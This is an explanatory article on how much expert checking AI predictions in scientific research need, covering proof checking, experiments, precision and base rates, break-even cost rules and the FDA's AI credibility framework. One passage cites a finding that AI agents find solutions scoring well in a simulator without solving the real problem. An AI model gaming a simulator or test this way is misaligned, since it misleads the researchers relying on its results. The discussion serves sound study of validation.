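# How Much Expert Checking AI Predictions Need in Scientific Discovery

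## Predictions, checks and errors

In human-in-the-loop validation, people with relevant expertise examine an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. In scientific research, that output may be a score for how strongly a molecule should act on a protein, a crystal structure, a hypothesis, a mathematical proof or a complete written finding. The system presents each of these as true or promising, but it remains a prediction until it is confirmed. A check is any step that could show the prediction to be wrong.

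AI has made predictions quick to produce, but many checks remain slow. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with the proof-checking program Lean. Cory-Wright observes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily expand as fast as AI generates ideas. Part of this gap is easy to miss because, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) note in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, "discovery" in drug and materials research often means only that someone has proposed a candidate. The candidate may not have been made or tested.

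"Human in the loop" is a loose phrase. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to any system in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) includes people who label data, though labeling training data doesn't involve checking predictions. Validation is narrower and can be arranged in two ways, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes from a taxonomy by Baum and Laux. A person is *in* the loop when the process cannot produce its output without them, for example when no compound goes to the laboratory until a chemist approves it. A person is *on* the loop when the process runs by itself but they can halt or override it. Both arrangements determine who can stop a wrong prediction, but not how likely that person is to notice that it is wrong.

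### Four kinds of check

The check most people picture is a specialist reading through the argument, structure or data for something that cannot be right. Some of the knowledge this requires is never published. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, describe the experienced researcher who recognises a result that looks too clean, or a curve with the wrong shape, and cannot fully say why. An expert can therefore reject a prediction by reading, or find no flaw in the argument, but cannot establish by reading alone that a molecule does in the test tube what the argument says it will. Fluent text makes the reader's job harder, because polish is not evidence for or against a claim. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that generation produces plausible results, so checks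 have to assess whether those results are reliable.

Independent re-analysis starts from the data or the code instead of the write-up. Someone reruns the calculation, or repeats it by a different method, and checks whether the answer is the same. Agreement establishes that the result follows from the data and, if the method differed, that it does not depend on one analyst's choices. Re-analysis will not catch errors in the data itself. It may also be only partly independent. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) note in *Discovery Foundation Models* that two reviewers can share the same underlying AI model, and that a replication can reuse the original protocol and analysis. They want reports to state what differed between checks instead of how many checkers there were. Often the material needed for re-analysis is not available. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined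 24 automated research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

Formal proof checking works where someone can write the claim in a formal language. A program such as Lean then tests every step, and a pass establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A human still has to check whether that statement is the one the paper announces. Xena reports that, of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. A pass also does not show that the prose proof is correct, because an AI system that translates it into Lean can change the argument, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*. Outside mathematics, choosing the axioms is itself a problem, because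 the natural sciences have no agreed set, as Cornelio and colleagues note. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes that the AI system suggest the missing assumptions and the researcher approve or reject each one.

Physical experiment is the only one of the four that can establish what a substance does. Somebody makes the compound, adds it to the protein and measures the effect. But the result is an outcome measured under particular conditions. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes this from a scientific interpretation that survives another test. A compound may look active, for example, because a reagent was contaminated or an instrument drifted.

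Yang and colleagues hold that no single validator is strongest for every kind of claim. Ding and colleagues roughly rank the four kinds of check, with formal verifiers in the top tier, executable tests and physical measurement below, and human judgment at the bottom with the opinions of AI models. The first view is more useful for choosing a check, because a proof checker can't help determine whether a compound is toxic.

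### Ten thousand compounds

Suppose a laboratory wants to find which of its 10,000 compounds block a certain enzyme, and 100 of them do. An AI model scores all 10,000 and accepts 500, of which 80 block the enzyme.

| | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Model rejects | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all candidates that are valid, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Precision, which laboratory screeners also call the hit rate, is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, here 80 in 500, or 16%. Recall is the share of all valid candidates that the model accepted, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The 420 inactive compounds on the accepted list are false positives, and the 20 active compounds among the 9,500 rejected are false negatives.

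Testing the accepted compounds reveals the false positives, each of which uses up an experiment. False negatives go unnoticed because the rejected compounds are never tested. A laboratory that tests all 500 accepted compounds will therefore learn the model's precision but not its recall. The 80% recall is known here only because the example assumes from the start that there are 100 actives.

A precision of 16% is sixteen times better than chance, since 500 compounds picked at random would contain about five actives. The model wrongly accepts only 4.2% of the inactive compounds (420 of 9,900), but these make up 84% of what it accepts because the library contains so many inactive compounds. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 2% if the library had 10 actives in 10,000, and rise to about 68% if it had 1,000. A precision figure therefore does not carry over to a set of candidates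 with a different base rate.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is misleading here. The model is right about 80 actives and 9,480 inactives, so its accuracy is 95.6%. A rule that rejects every compound is right about all 9,900 inactives, so its accuracy is 99%, even though it finds no actives.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, raise the same objection to accuracy as a yardstick for AI systems that vet proposed solutions to research problems, where valid solutions are also rare. They first cap the false negative rate (FNR), the share of valid candidates that the system wrongly rejects. Within that cap they maximise the true negative rate (TNR), the share of invalid candidates that it correctly rejects. One of the caps in their experiments is 5%; the compound model, which loses 20 actives in 100, would fail it. The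 expert's workload follows from the same quantities. With *p* for the base rate, the number of candidates that someone must review for each valid one retained is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

For the compounds, this gives 1 + (0.99 × 0.0424) / (0.01 × 0.80), or 6.25. This is the inverse of precision, 500 / 80, but the formula also shows which rates it depends on. If the base rate were 0.1%, the chemist would have to check about 54 compounds for every active one.

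Many models also attach a confidence to each prediction. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. If the model had given each of its 500 accepted compounds a 90% chance of being active, good calibration would require about 450 actives, but there are only 80. Its ranking could still be excellent, since the accepted compounds make up a twentieth of the library and include four fifths of the actives, but nobody could use the 90% to decide which compounds to leave untested. Miscalibration is also a danger in fundamental physics, where researchers train fast models to replace slow simulations. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) warns that a miscalibrated replacement can lead to false discoveries or obscure real signals.

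Unlike these terms, which describe the model, the detection rate describes the check. It is the chance that a check catches an error that is there. Suppose a chemist reviews the case for each of the 500 accepted compounds, with a detection rate of 70%. The chemist rejects 294 of the 420 false positives and misses 126. If the chemist rejects no active compounds, 206 compounds remain, 80 of them active, and precision rises from 16% to 39%. That assumption is optimistic. If the chemist also rejects a tenth of the active compounds, 72 of them remain and recall drops from 80% to 72%. The 70% detection rate is assumed for this example; in practice, someone has to measure it.

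### Three questions in one

The question "Is it validated?" combines at least three questions, and writers on the subject disagree about what "validated" means. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) uses "validation" to mean the authors' own check that their results reproduce. An AI system's result can pass that check and still be, in the paper's terms, verified without being understood.

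A chemist about to spend a year on a single compound needs to know whether the prediction for that compound is right. The batch's precision of 16% gives only the starting odds. Finding out whether any one prediction is right takes a decisive check of that item, repeated if much depends on it, and the other 499 don't have to be checked first.

Someone else, deciding whether to keep using the model, wants to know what share of the batch is right. Testing a random sample of the 500 can estimate this precision without establishing the truth about every compound. If recall matters, a sample of the rejects must be tested too. The samples must be random because a few successes picked out by the developer are almost no evidence about the rest. Grosso and colleagues describe a similar problem in particle physics, where a model's simulated detector signal may look realistic when someone inspects a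 single example, but only a comparison of whole distributions can show whether the model gets the statistics right.

A correct finding may still not be new or useful. All 80 actives might be well-known drugs, or too toxic to give to anyone. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) separates checking correctness from checking scientific contribution, and Yang and colleagues likewise judge novelty, importance and validity separately. They add that when a literature search doesn't turn up a claim, the reason may be that the claim is wrong.

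These judgments can differ widely, as they did for the crystals predicted by GNoME, a Google DeepMind model. GNoME searched for structures that met a computable criterion of stability. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) then assessed its proposals for novelty, practical use and whether current technology could make them. Bisht and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority failed on at least one of these counts. Such assessments take a lot of expert time per item, and no single assay replaces them. But they are worth making only for candidates already proved correct, which in the example means 80 compounds instead of 500.

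### What a decisive check costs

How much of its AI output a field can check depends on how much time and money a conclusive check takes. In mathematics, such checks are quick and inexpensive. Bisht and colleagues write that a proof assistant verifies a result or returns a detailed error trace within seconds. Writing a proof in the form the assistant needs takes more time, but is now inexpensive too. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public service for writing Lean proofs, reports a median of 59 minutes per solved problem on PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition. It also reports 80% coverage at a cost of 18 cents, including failed runs.

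Very large proofs are an exception. The Xena post describes a request from Anthropic to look at the company's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Checking predictions is slower by orders of magnitude in materials science. Bisht and colleagues estimate that a density functional theory calculation takes hours. The calculation uses quantum mechanics to approximate a material's energy, which is only a proxy for stability. An attempt to synthesise the material can take months, and someone must still interpret the product before it counts as evidence.

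In physics, checking predictions depends a good deal on whether researchers can repeat the event. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second under controlled conditions, while cosmologists have only one universe to observe. Even at the collider, a comprehensive analysis may need one to ten billion simulated events, each taking one to ten seconds to compute, according to Grosso and colleagues. A single processor would need roughly 30 to 3,000 years to run them.

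Biologists have few exact laws from which to derive answers, so they mostly have to do experiments by hand. In medicine, the gold standard according to Cornelio and colleagues is the randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. A trial needs willing patients, ethical approval and enough time for the outcome to appear, so clinical researchers also fall back on observational studies and pooled analyses of existing data. For some claims, no decisive check is available. NeurIPS's *AI for Science*, the announcement of a 2026 workshop on verification, describes ground truth that may be "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable".

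It makes sense to run the decisive check on every prediction when it takes seconds, and it then does little harm if few predictions are correct. But if the check takes months, a laboratory can run it on only a handful of predictions and must choose them using faster checks, which will let through some errors and reject some valid candidates.

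## When a check is worth its cost

Scientists who use AI spend part of the time it saves them checking its output. *AI in Science* (2026) by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group, combines 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs and 46% spend more than a quarter, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

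About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These percentages are rough because they rest on the scientists' own estimates and, as Hall points out, the online panels used for recruitment may have drawn too many frequent AI users. The study also did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, as Codreanu said in Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A longer backlog could mean that good ideas are waiting to be tested, or that AI has made it easy to write down ideas that aren't worth testing.

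Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial, which did not rely on people's impressions of their own bottlenecks. The trial gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs code. Six months later, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for a social science paper, so the extra papers may appear later. Some of the AI use was itself checking. In the group given Claude Code, 39% used AI for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different analytical choices, compared with 28% of the control group.

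Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. Chat records miss any checking done elsewhere, such as looking up a cited paper, so a third understates the full rate.

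One well-known result doesn't belong with this evidence. A widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings, and asked for its withdrawal. (The 44% in the 2026 survey is an unrelated figure.)

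### Why a much faster step speeds a project only a little

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on prediction and 60 on everything else, and AI makes the prediction step 20 times faster. The 40 days shrink to 2 and the 60 days stay as they were, so the project now takes 62 days. It runs 100 / 62, or about 1.6 times, faster. In general, if a step takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

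1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even instantaneous predictions would raise the overall speedup only to 100 / 60, or 1.67, so making predictions 20 times faster already achieves nearly all the possible gain.

Checking uses up some of the 38 days the project saved. Nearly half of the surveyed people who saved time spend at least a quarter of it checking. If the team spends a quarter, or 9.5 days, the project takes 71.5 days and the speedup drops to a factor of 1.4. That is still a large gain, and a team that skipped the checking could easily lose more than 9.5 days by pursuing one wrong prediction in the laboratory.

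Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case that shows how the 60 days can dominate. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they had published, Co-Scientist, an AI agent, received the same problem and within two days produced five explanations, with the team's own ranked first. Penadés knew this answer was right because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A team that started from the AI's list would have saved years of searching, but would still have had to test the five explanations.

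Economists at Anthropic modelled the effect across whole fields in *How scientists use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that widespread use of current AI could raise scientific output 1.41 times in chemistry and 1.96 times in computing. If AI did all the non-physical work, the gain would be 15 to 16 times in some fields but only three to four times in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. These are modelled estimates of a field's output on a fixed budget, so they can't be compared directly with the duration of a single project, although they point in the same direction.

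A faster prediction step usually also produces more predictions, which the project sum leaves out. A laboratory that can test 10 candidates a week has no queue if it receives 8. If it receives 40, the queue grows by 30 every week, and speeding up prediction further makes it grow faster. Someone then has to decide which predictions are worth checking.

### The break-even rule

One way to decide whether to check a prediction is to compare the expected losses with and without the check. Let *e* be the chance that the prediction is wrong and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong prediction. Someone who acts without checking loses *e* × *L* on average.

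A check costs *c* and catches an error with a detection rate of *d*, so a share 1 − *d* of the errors still gets through. It may also raise a false alarm, rejecting a valid result. Let *a* be the chance of that when the result is valid, and *V* the value forfeited. Someone who checks first therefore pays, on average,

*c* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *e*)*aV*.

The check is worth making when this is less than *eL*, which simplifies to

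*e* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *a* × *V*.

The left side is the loss the check is expected to prevent, and the right side contains the check's price and the expected loss from wrongly rejecting a valid result.

Suppose a check costs $500 and detects 80% of errors, and acting on a wrong prediction would waste $50,000. Leaving aside false alarms for now, if the prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.80 × $50,000 = $2,000, four times its price. If the chance is 0.5%, the check prevents an expected loss of $200 and isn't worth making. It breaks even at a 1.25% chance of error.

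Whether an expert's check is worth its cost depends on the cost of the next step as well as the error rate. In the earlier compound example, 84% of the accepted compounds were inactive, and the chemist's reading caught 70% of these. Suppose the reading costs $500 per compound. If the next step is a $50 assay, the reading avoids an average of 0.84 × 0.70 × $50, or about $29, in wasted spending, so the laboratory should run the assay without it. If the next step is a $5,000 synthesis, the reading avoids about $2,900. The reading breaks even when the next step costs about $850.

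False alarms can make a check cost more than it saves. In the earlier example of a $50,000 decision with a 5% error chance, the check prevents $2,000 in expected losses. If dropping a valid result forfeits $20,000 and the check rejects 5% of valid results, false alarms cost 0.95 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $950. Adding the $500 price of the check brings the total to $1,450, so the check is still worthwhile. At a 10% false alarm rate, the total is $2,400 and it isn't. A laboratory can avoid much of this cost by re-examining results that fail the check instead of dropping them immediately, since a false alarm then costs only the price of the second look.

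### When to check again

With $5 million at stake, even a prediction with a 0.5% chance of error carries an expected loss of $25,000. The same $500 check is now plainly worth making, and so may be another one after it. If each check catches 80% of the errors that reach it, whatever the earlier checks missed, the expected loss falls by four fifths each time:

| Check | Expected loss before the check | Expected loss it prevents | Price | Worth making? |
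|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $25,000 | $20,000 | $500 | Yes |
| Second | $5,000 | $4,000 | $500 | Yes |
| Third | $1,000 | $800 | $500 | Yes |
| Fourth | $200 | $160 | $500 | No |

Three checks cost $1,500 and reduce the expected loss from $25,000 to $200. A fourth would cost more than the remaining $200. With the same prediction and reviewers, multiplying the stakes by a hundred therefore raises the number of checks worth paying for from zero to three.

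The table assumes that successive checks make errors independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a tenth of all errors are invisible to this kind of reviewer, perhaps because they come from contaminated samples that the write-up doesn't mention, and each reviewer catches eight ninths of the rest. One check still detects 80% of all errors. But the second now prevents about $2,200 in expected losses instead of $4,000, and the third only about $250, so the laboratory should stop at two. An expected loss of about $2,800 remains, including $2,500 from errors that more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't find.

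A different kind of check is worth more here than a third reading. If repeating the measurement in fresh samples caught 80% of the remaining errors, it would be worth up to about $2,200, compared with $250 for a third reading. The detection rate for single reviewers is 80% both in this case and in the one in the table, so it can't distinguish them. That requires measuring how often reviewers miss the same errors, which a later section on keeping expert checks independent covers.

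AI reviewers may overlap in the errors they miss more than their number suggests. Bisht and colleagues gave hypothesis-generation tasks in two natural sciences to 12 leading models from four providers, and the models converged on similar hypotheses. The experiment measured what models propose, not which errors they overlook, but models that share assumptions when proposing ideas may well share them when reviewing. Bisht and colleagues also argue that when one AI agent criticises another's suggestions, the critic chooses among candidates the underlying model has already produced, so it can reorder them but can't add a missing one.

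Simulations have a similar limitation. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) recommends them as filters but not as replacements for experiments. Simulations are often crude approximations, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator without solving the real problem. Such a solution would score well again in a second run of the same simulator.

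### Where the numbers come from

In practice, a laboratory doesn't know the exact chance that a prediction is wrong. The obvious estimate comes from the model's own confidence, and the rule is very sensitive to it. At a loss of $50,000, a chemist who trusts a stated confidence of 99.5% will skip the $500 check. If such predictions are in fact wrong 5% of the time, each skipped check gives up an expected $1,500. Skipping the check is then the wrong decision every time, even though 95% of these predictions are right and the model could look nearly perfect to its users.

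Some models give confidence estimates that researchers can use. In one article, Google DeepMind cites its protein structure model AlphaFold, which gives a confidence estimate for each part of a predicted structure. Google DeepMind also says there that calibration across more open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem. A confidence figure for a hypothesis or a written argument is therefore weak grounds for skipping a check until someone has compared such figures with outcomes on similar predictions.

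The rule should also use the chance of an error anywhere in the material someone will act on. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the work on Co-Scientist, says in the same article that one hallucinated claim on page 10 of an output can invalidate the whole output. If a report makes 100 claims, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 39%. A reader who depends on all 100 claims should use 39% in the rule, but if they need only one claim, they can check just that one.

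Losses are harder to estimate than error rates, because many of them are never recorded as expenses. Tomašev and colleagues quote an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug molecule to market, but a wrong prediction about a molecule rarely costs that much, since cell tests, animal studies and early trials can catch the error first. The relevant loss is what people will spend or suffer before the next stage would reveal the error. It is small for a compound about to enter a cell assay, and very large for a safety claim that nobody will test again before patients take the drug.

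Tomašev and colleagues note that not all outcomes can be compared with one another or reduced to economic value, and that the impact of a line of research can't always be estimated in advance. The rule can still help in these cases if the laboratory uses it to calculate how large a loss would justify the check. If a prediction has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a $500 check that detects 80% of errors breaks even at a loss of $125,000. The laboratory then has to judge only whether a mistake would be worse than losing $125,000, as injuring a trial participant would be. This is often easy even when the exact loss is unknown. Where many predictions could do similar harm, it is simpler to make this judgment once for the whole group, or tier, as the next section describes.

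Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. A group that publishes a false finding may lose little, while other laboratories spend months building on it. If the group counts only its own losses, it will check too little, even if its other estimates are correct.

### More checking capacity or better candidates

The same imbalance appears across a whole field, and people who agree that checking is the bottleneck disagree about what to do. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* gives the most general account of how the imbalance arose. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, which kept out a good deal of unreliable work before any referee saw it. AI has removed much of that effort, but it has reduced the effort of checking a paper by much less. Peer review can cope only while the total effort of checking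 papers stays within what the community can supply.

The paper gives two reasons to doubt that better AI would solve this by making fewer mistakes and catching more of them. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems, since they profit from whatever looks plausible. Also, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker must still be applied to each paper separately. The first reason is stronger. If an AI checker became reliable and cost about as much to run as the generator, journals could run it on every submission. The second reason would then matter much less for errors visible in the text, although the checker would still miss errors that only an experiment can reveal.

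Google DeepMind concludes that governments and funders should pay for more experiments. It wants public laboratories to rent out bench space and instrument time for testing computational predictions, and it wants public investment in automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of these. Google DeepMind makes the agents that produce the hypotheses, so it would benefit if others expanded the capacity to test them. It is also paying for some of that capacity itself, including a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also argue that without major investment, the cost of physical validation will barely change and automating ideas will only move the backlog to laboratory testing.

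Money can't expand every kind of check. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate some chemistry experiments but little else, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Cells take time to grow even in an automated laboratory. Clinical trials need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make eligible volunteers scarcer by helping to aim treatments at narrower groups of patients.

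The alternative is to test fewer, better candidates in the lab. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that in mathematics and program search, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. But biomedical tests are too slow and expensive for a method that relies on so many failures.

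Suppose a laboratory tests 100 candidates a year at $5,000 each and 16 prove active. It could spend another $500,000 to double its capacity and find up to 16 more, though probably fewer, because a laboratory that ranks its candidates tests the most promising first. Or it could improve its selection until 32 of every 100 candidates tested prove active, and find 16 more without running any additional tests. Better selection is therefore worth up to $500,000 a year to this laboratory. It is the better purchase while precision is low, but once most of the tested candidates work, only more tests can yield more discoveries.

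An example from Google DeepMind suggests that its AI system, Co-Scientist, can select good candidates for testing. Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's helped. Five drugs are far too few to establish a hit rate, and developers tend to report their products' successes, but the comparison needed only a handful of assays.

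Stricter selection also discards some valid candidates, and unusual ones are the most likely to be lost. About half of the surveyed scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, according to Gamble. Codreanu suggests in the same interview that AI could score hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but someone has to decide how to weigh an easy, minor result against an expensive long shot. If a ranking rewards only the chance of success, labs will mostly test what researchers already suspected.

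The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because test results improve later selection. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses. The model then chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. Journals rarely publish failures, so most AI models are trained without them. A laboratory that records its failed tests can use them to improve later selection, which is a reason to pay for somewhat more testing than the immediate discoveries would justify.

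Reducing the number of candidates, as opposed to improving their quality, would help if a person has to look at each one. A chemist with a ranked list of a million compounds can ignore all but the top hundred, so the rest add almost no work. Limits on volume make more sense for journals, where an editor has to look at every submission. In October 2025, for example, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write.

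*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* proposes a third option, making each paper quicker to check. Authors usually know which evidence supports which claim and what they have assumed, but ordinary prose obscures much of this, so every reviewer has to reconstruct it. The paper suggests that authors also supply a "blueprint", a map of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions that marks the links between them, so that a reviewer can examine one link at a time. It includes a working prototype. An author prepares the blueprint once and it saves time for every later checker, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many people check the paper. If a blueprint takes ten hours to prepare and saves each careful reader one hour, it breaks even at the tenth reader. Many papers never get ten careful readers, but a paper whose result other laboratories intend to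 build on probably will.

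## Matching the rigour of a check to the harm of a mistake

The break-even rule requires a loss in dollars, which nobody can estimate for many scientific mistakes, such as a wrong crystal structure that stays in a public database for five years. A laboratory can still judge that this mistake is worse than a wasted assay and less bad than an injured volunteer. It can therefore group its predictions into tiers by how much harm a mistake would do, and set the minimum checks once for each tier.

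A prediction's tier should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, not on how likely the model is to be wrong. If high confidence could lower the tier, the model's confident errors would be the most likely to escape checking. A laboratory can add checks when a prediction looks doubtful, but a high confidence score shouldn't reduce the checks below the tier's minimum.

### Five questions

Three tiers are enough for most laboratories, and five questions can assign them.

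A prediction's starting tier depends on the worst outcome that could plausibly follow if someone acts on it and it is wrong. It starts in the lowest tier if the team would lose only a little of its own time and material, in the middle tier if the mistake would waste months of work, and in the top tier if the mistake could injure someone.

If a mistake can't be undone, the prediction moves up a tier. A chemist can repeat a failed synthesis, but a biologist who uses up the last of a patient's tissue sample can't get it back.

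An error in an AI prediction is less dangerous when the decision also rests on other evidence that could overrule the prediction, provided that evidence is independent of the AI. A doctor who sees only the model's score, for example, adds very little.

A prediction can move down a tier if strong separate evidence supports it or if a reliable later step would catch an error. The later step counts only if it comes before the harm and someone will carry it out. Having both still moves the prediction down only one tier, because the same test often serves as both.

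How many others will build on the result? Wide reuse moves the prediction up.

If a mistake could permanently injure someone, the prediction should stay in the top tier whatever the other answers are. A points total would be simpler, but it would allow four reassuring answers to cancel out one showing that a mistake could kill someone.

### The FDA's seven steps

Two of these questions, about the harm and about reliance on the AI, are central to a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness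 or quality. The draft describes seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, meaning evidence-based trust in its performance for a particular use.

In step 1, the company states the question the model will help answer. The FDA gives two invented examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to know which participants are at low risk and could go home. Drug B comes in vials that hold several doses, and its manufacturer wants to know whether each vial contains the right volume.

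In step 2 the company defines the context of use, which covers what the model will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. For Drug A, the model alone sorts the participants, using their baseline characteristics and laboratory values. For Drug B, an AI system examines images of every vial, but staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch.

Step 3 assesses model risk by combining model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the model's evidence has relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong. Drug A rates high on both, so its model risk is high. The consequence is high because a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction where nobody can treat it. Drug B's consequence is also high, since a wrong volume can lead to medication errors, but the separate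 measurements make the model's influence low, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

The company has to rate the consequence of a wrong decision as if the model didn't exist. It can't lower that rating because the model plays only a small part in the decision, which is counted separately as influence. Model risk also depends on how the model is used. The same toxicity model could carry little risk when it sorts compounds for a cell test and a great deal when it helps to set a dose.

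Drug B's medium rating also depends on how many vials the staff measure. If 1% of the vials are wrongly filled and the AI system misses them all, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one of them. A manufacturer that rates the model's influence as low should be able to show that its sample would reveal the faults the model misses.

Step 4 is a plan for testing the model, which takes more work when the model risk is higher. The FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models. For high-risk ones, it may want a full account of the model, its data, its training and its evaluation, with stricter performance criteria. The test data should be independent of the development data, for example from a different clinical trial. If a person will work with the model, the company should test how well the two perform together before counting that person's involvement as a safeguard.

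In steps 5 and 6, the company carries out the plan and reports the results, including any departures from the plan. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its intended use. The FDA lists five options if it isn't. The company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that limit the risk, change the modelling approach, or drop or revise the intended use.

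Checking predictions against other evidence can greatly reduce harmful mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people taking Drug A would have the reaction, and the model wrongly clears two of them to go home. If the company adds a blood test that flags 80% of the people the model misses, the expected number sent home by mistake falls from 2 to 0.4. But the test has to measure something the model doesn't already use. The FDA's example model uses laboratory values, and repeating one of those tests would catch few of its mistakes.

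### Where the framework came from and where it stands

The FDA based the main ideas of the first three steps on ASME V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for verifying and validating computer models of medical devices. Engineers wrote it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stress on an implant. Its risk assessment is easy to apply to AI because it concerns the decision, not how the model works. Its approach to showing that a model works is harder to apply, because an engineer can check a physics model's equations, but a model that has learned from data may fail on data of a different kind. This is why so much of step 4 concerns datasets.

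The guidance is still a draft and binds nobody. No final version appears among the 2026 entries, which run to 20 October, in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*. High-level turnover at the agency has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

A closely related international guideline, M15, is already final. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree on common standards. The FDA issued it in June 2026, and it took effect in the European Union in July. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published the European text as *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). The guideline covers computer modelling in drug development, including machine learning, and also draws on ASME V&V 40. Companies have to justify every rating,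 and a model that is the only source of evidence should generally be rated as high influence.

M15 is less definite than the FDA's draft about what to do when the ratings for influence and consequence differ. The more important of the two may determine the overall risk, so a company could reasonably rate Drug B's vials as high risk instead of medium. The written justification therefore matters more than the label, because another expert can examine and dispute the reasoning.

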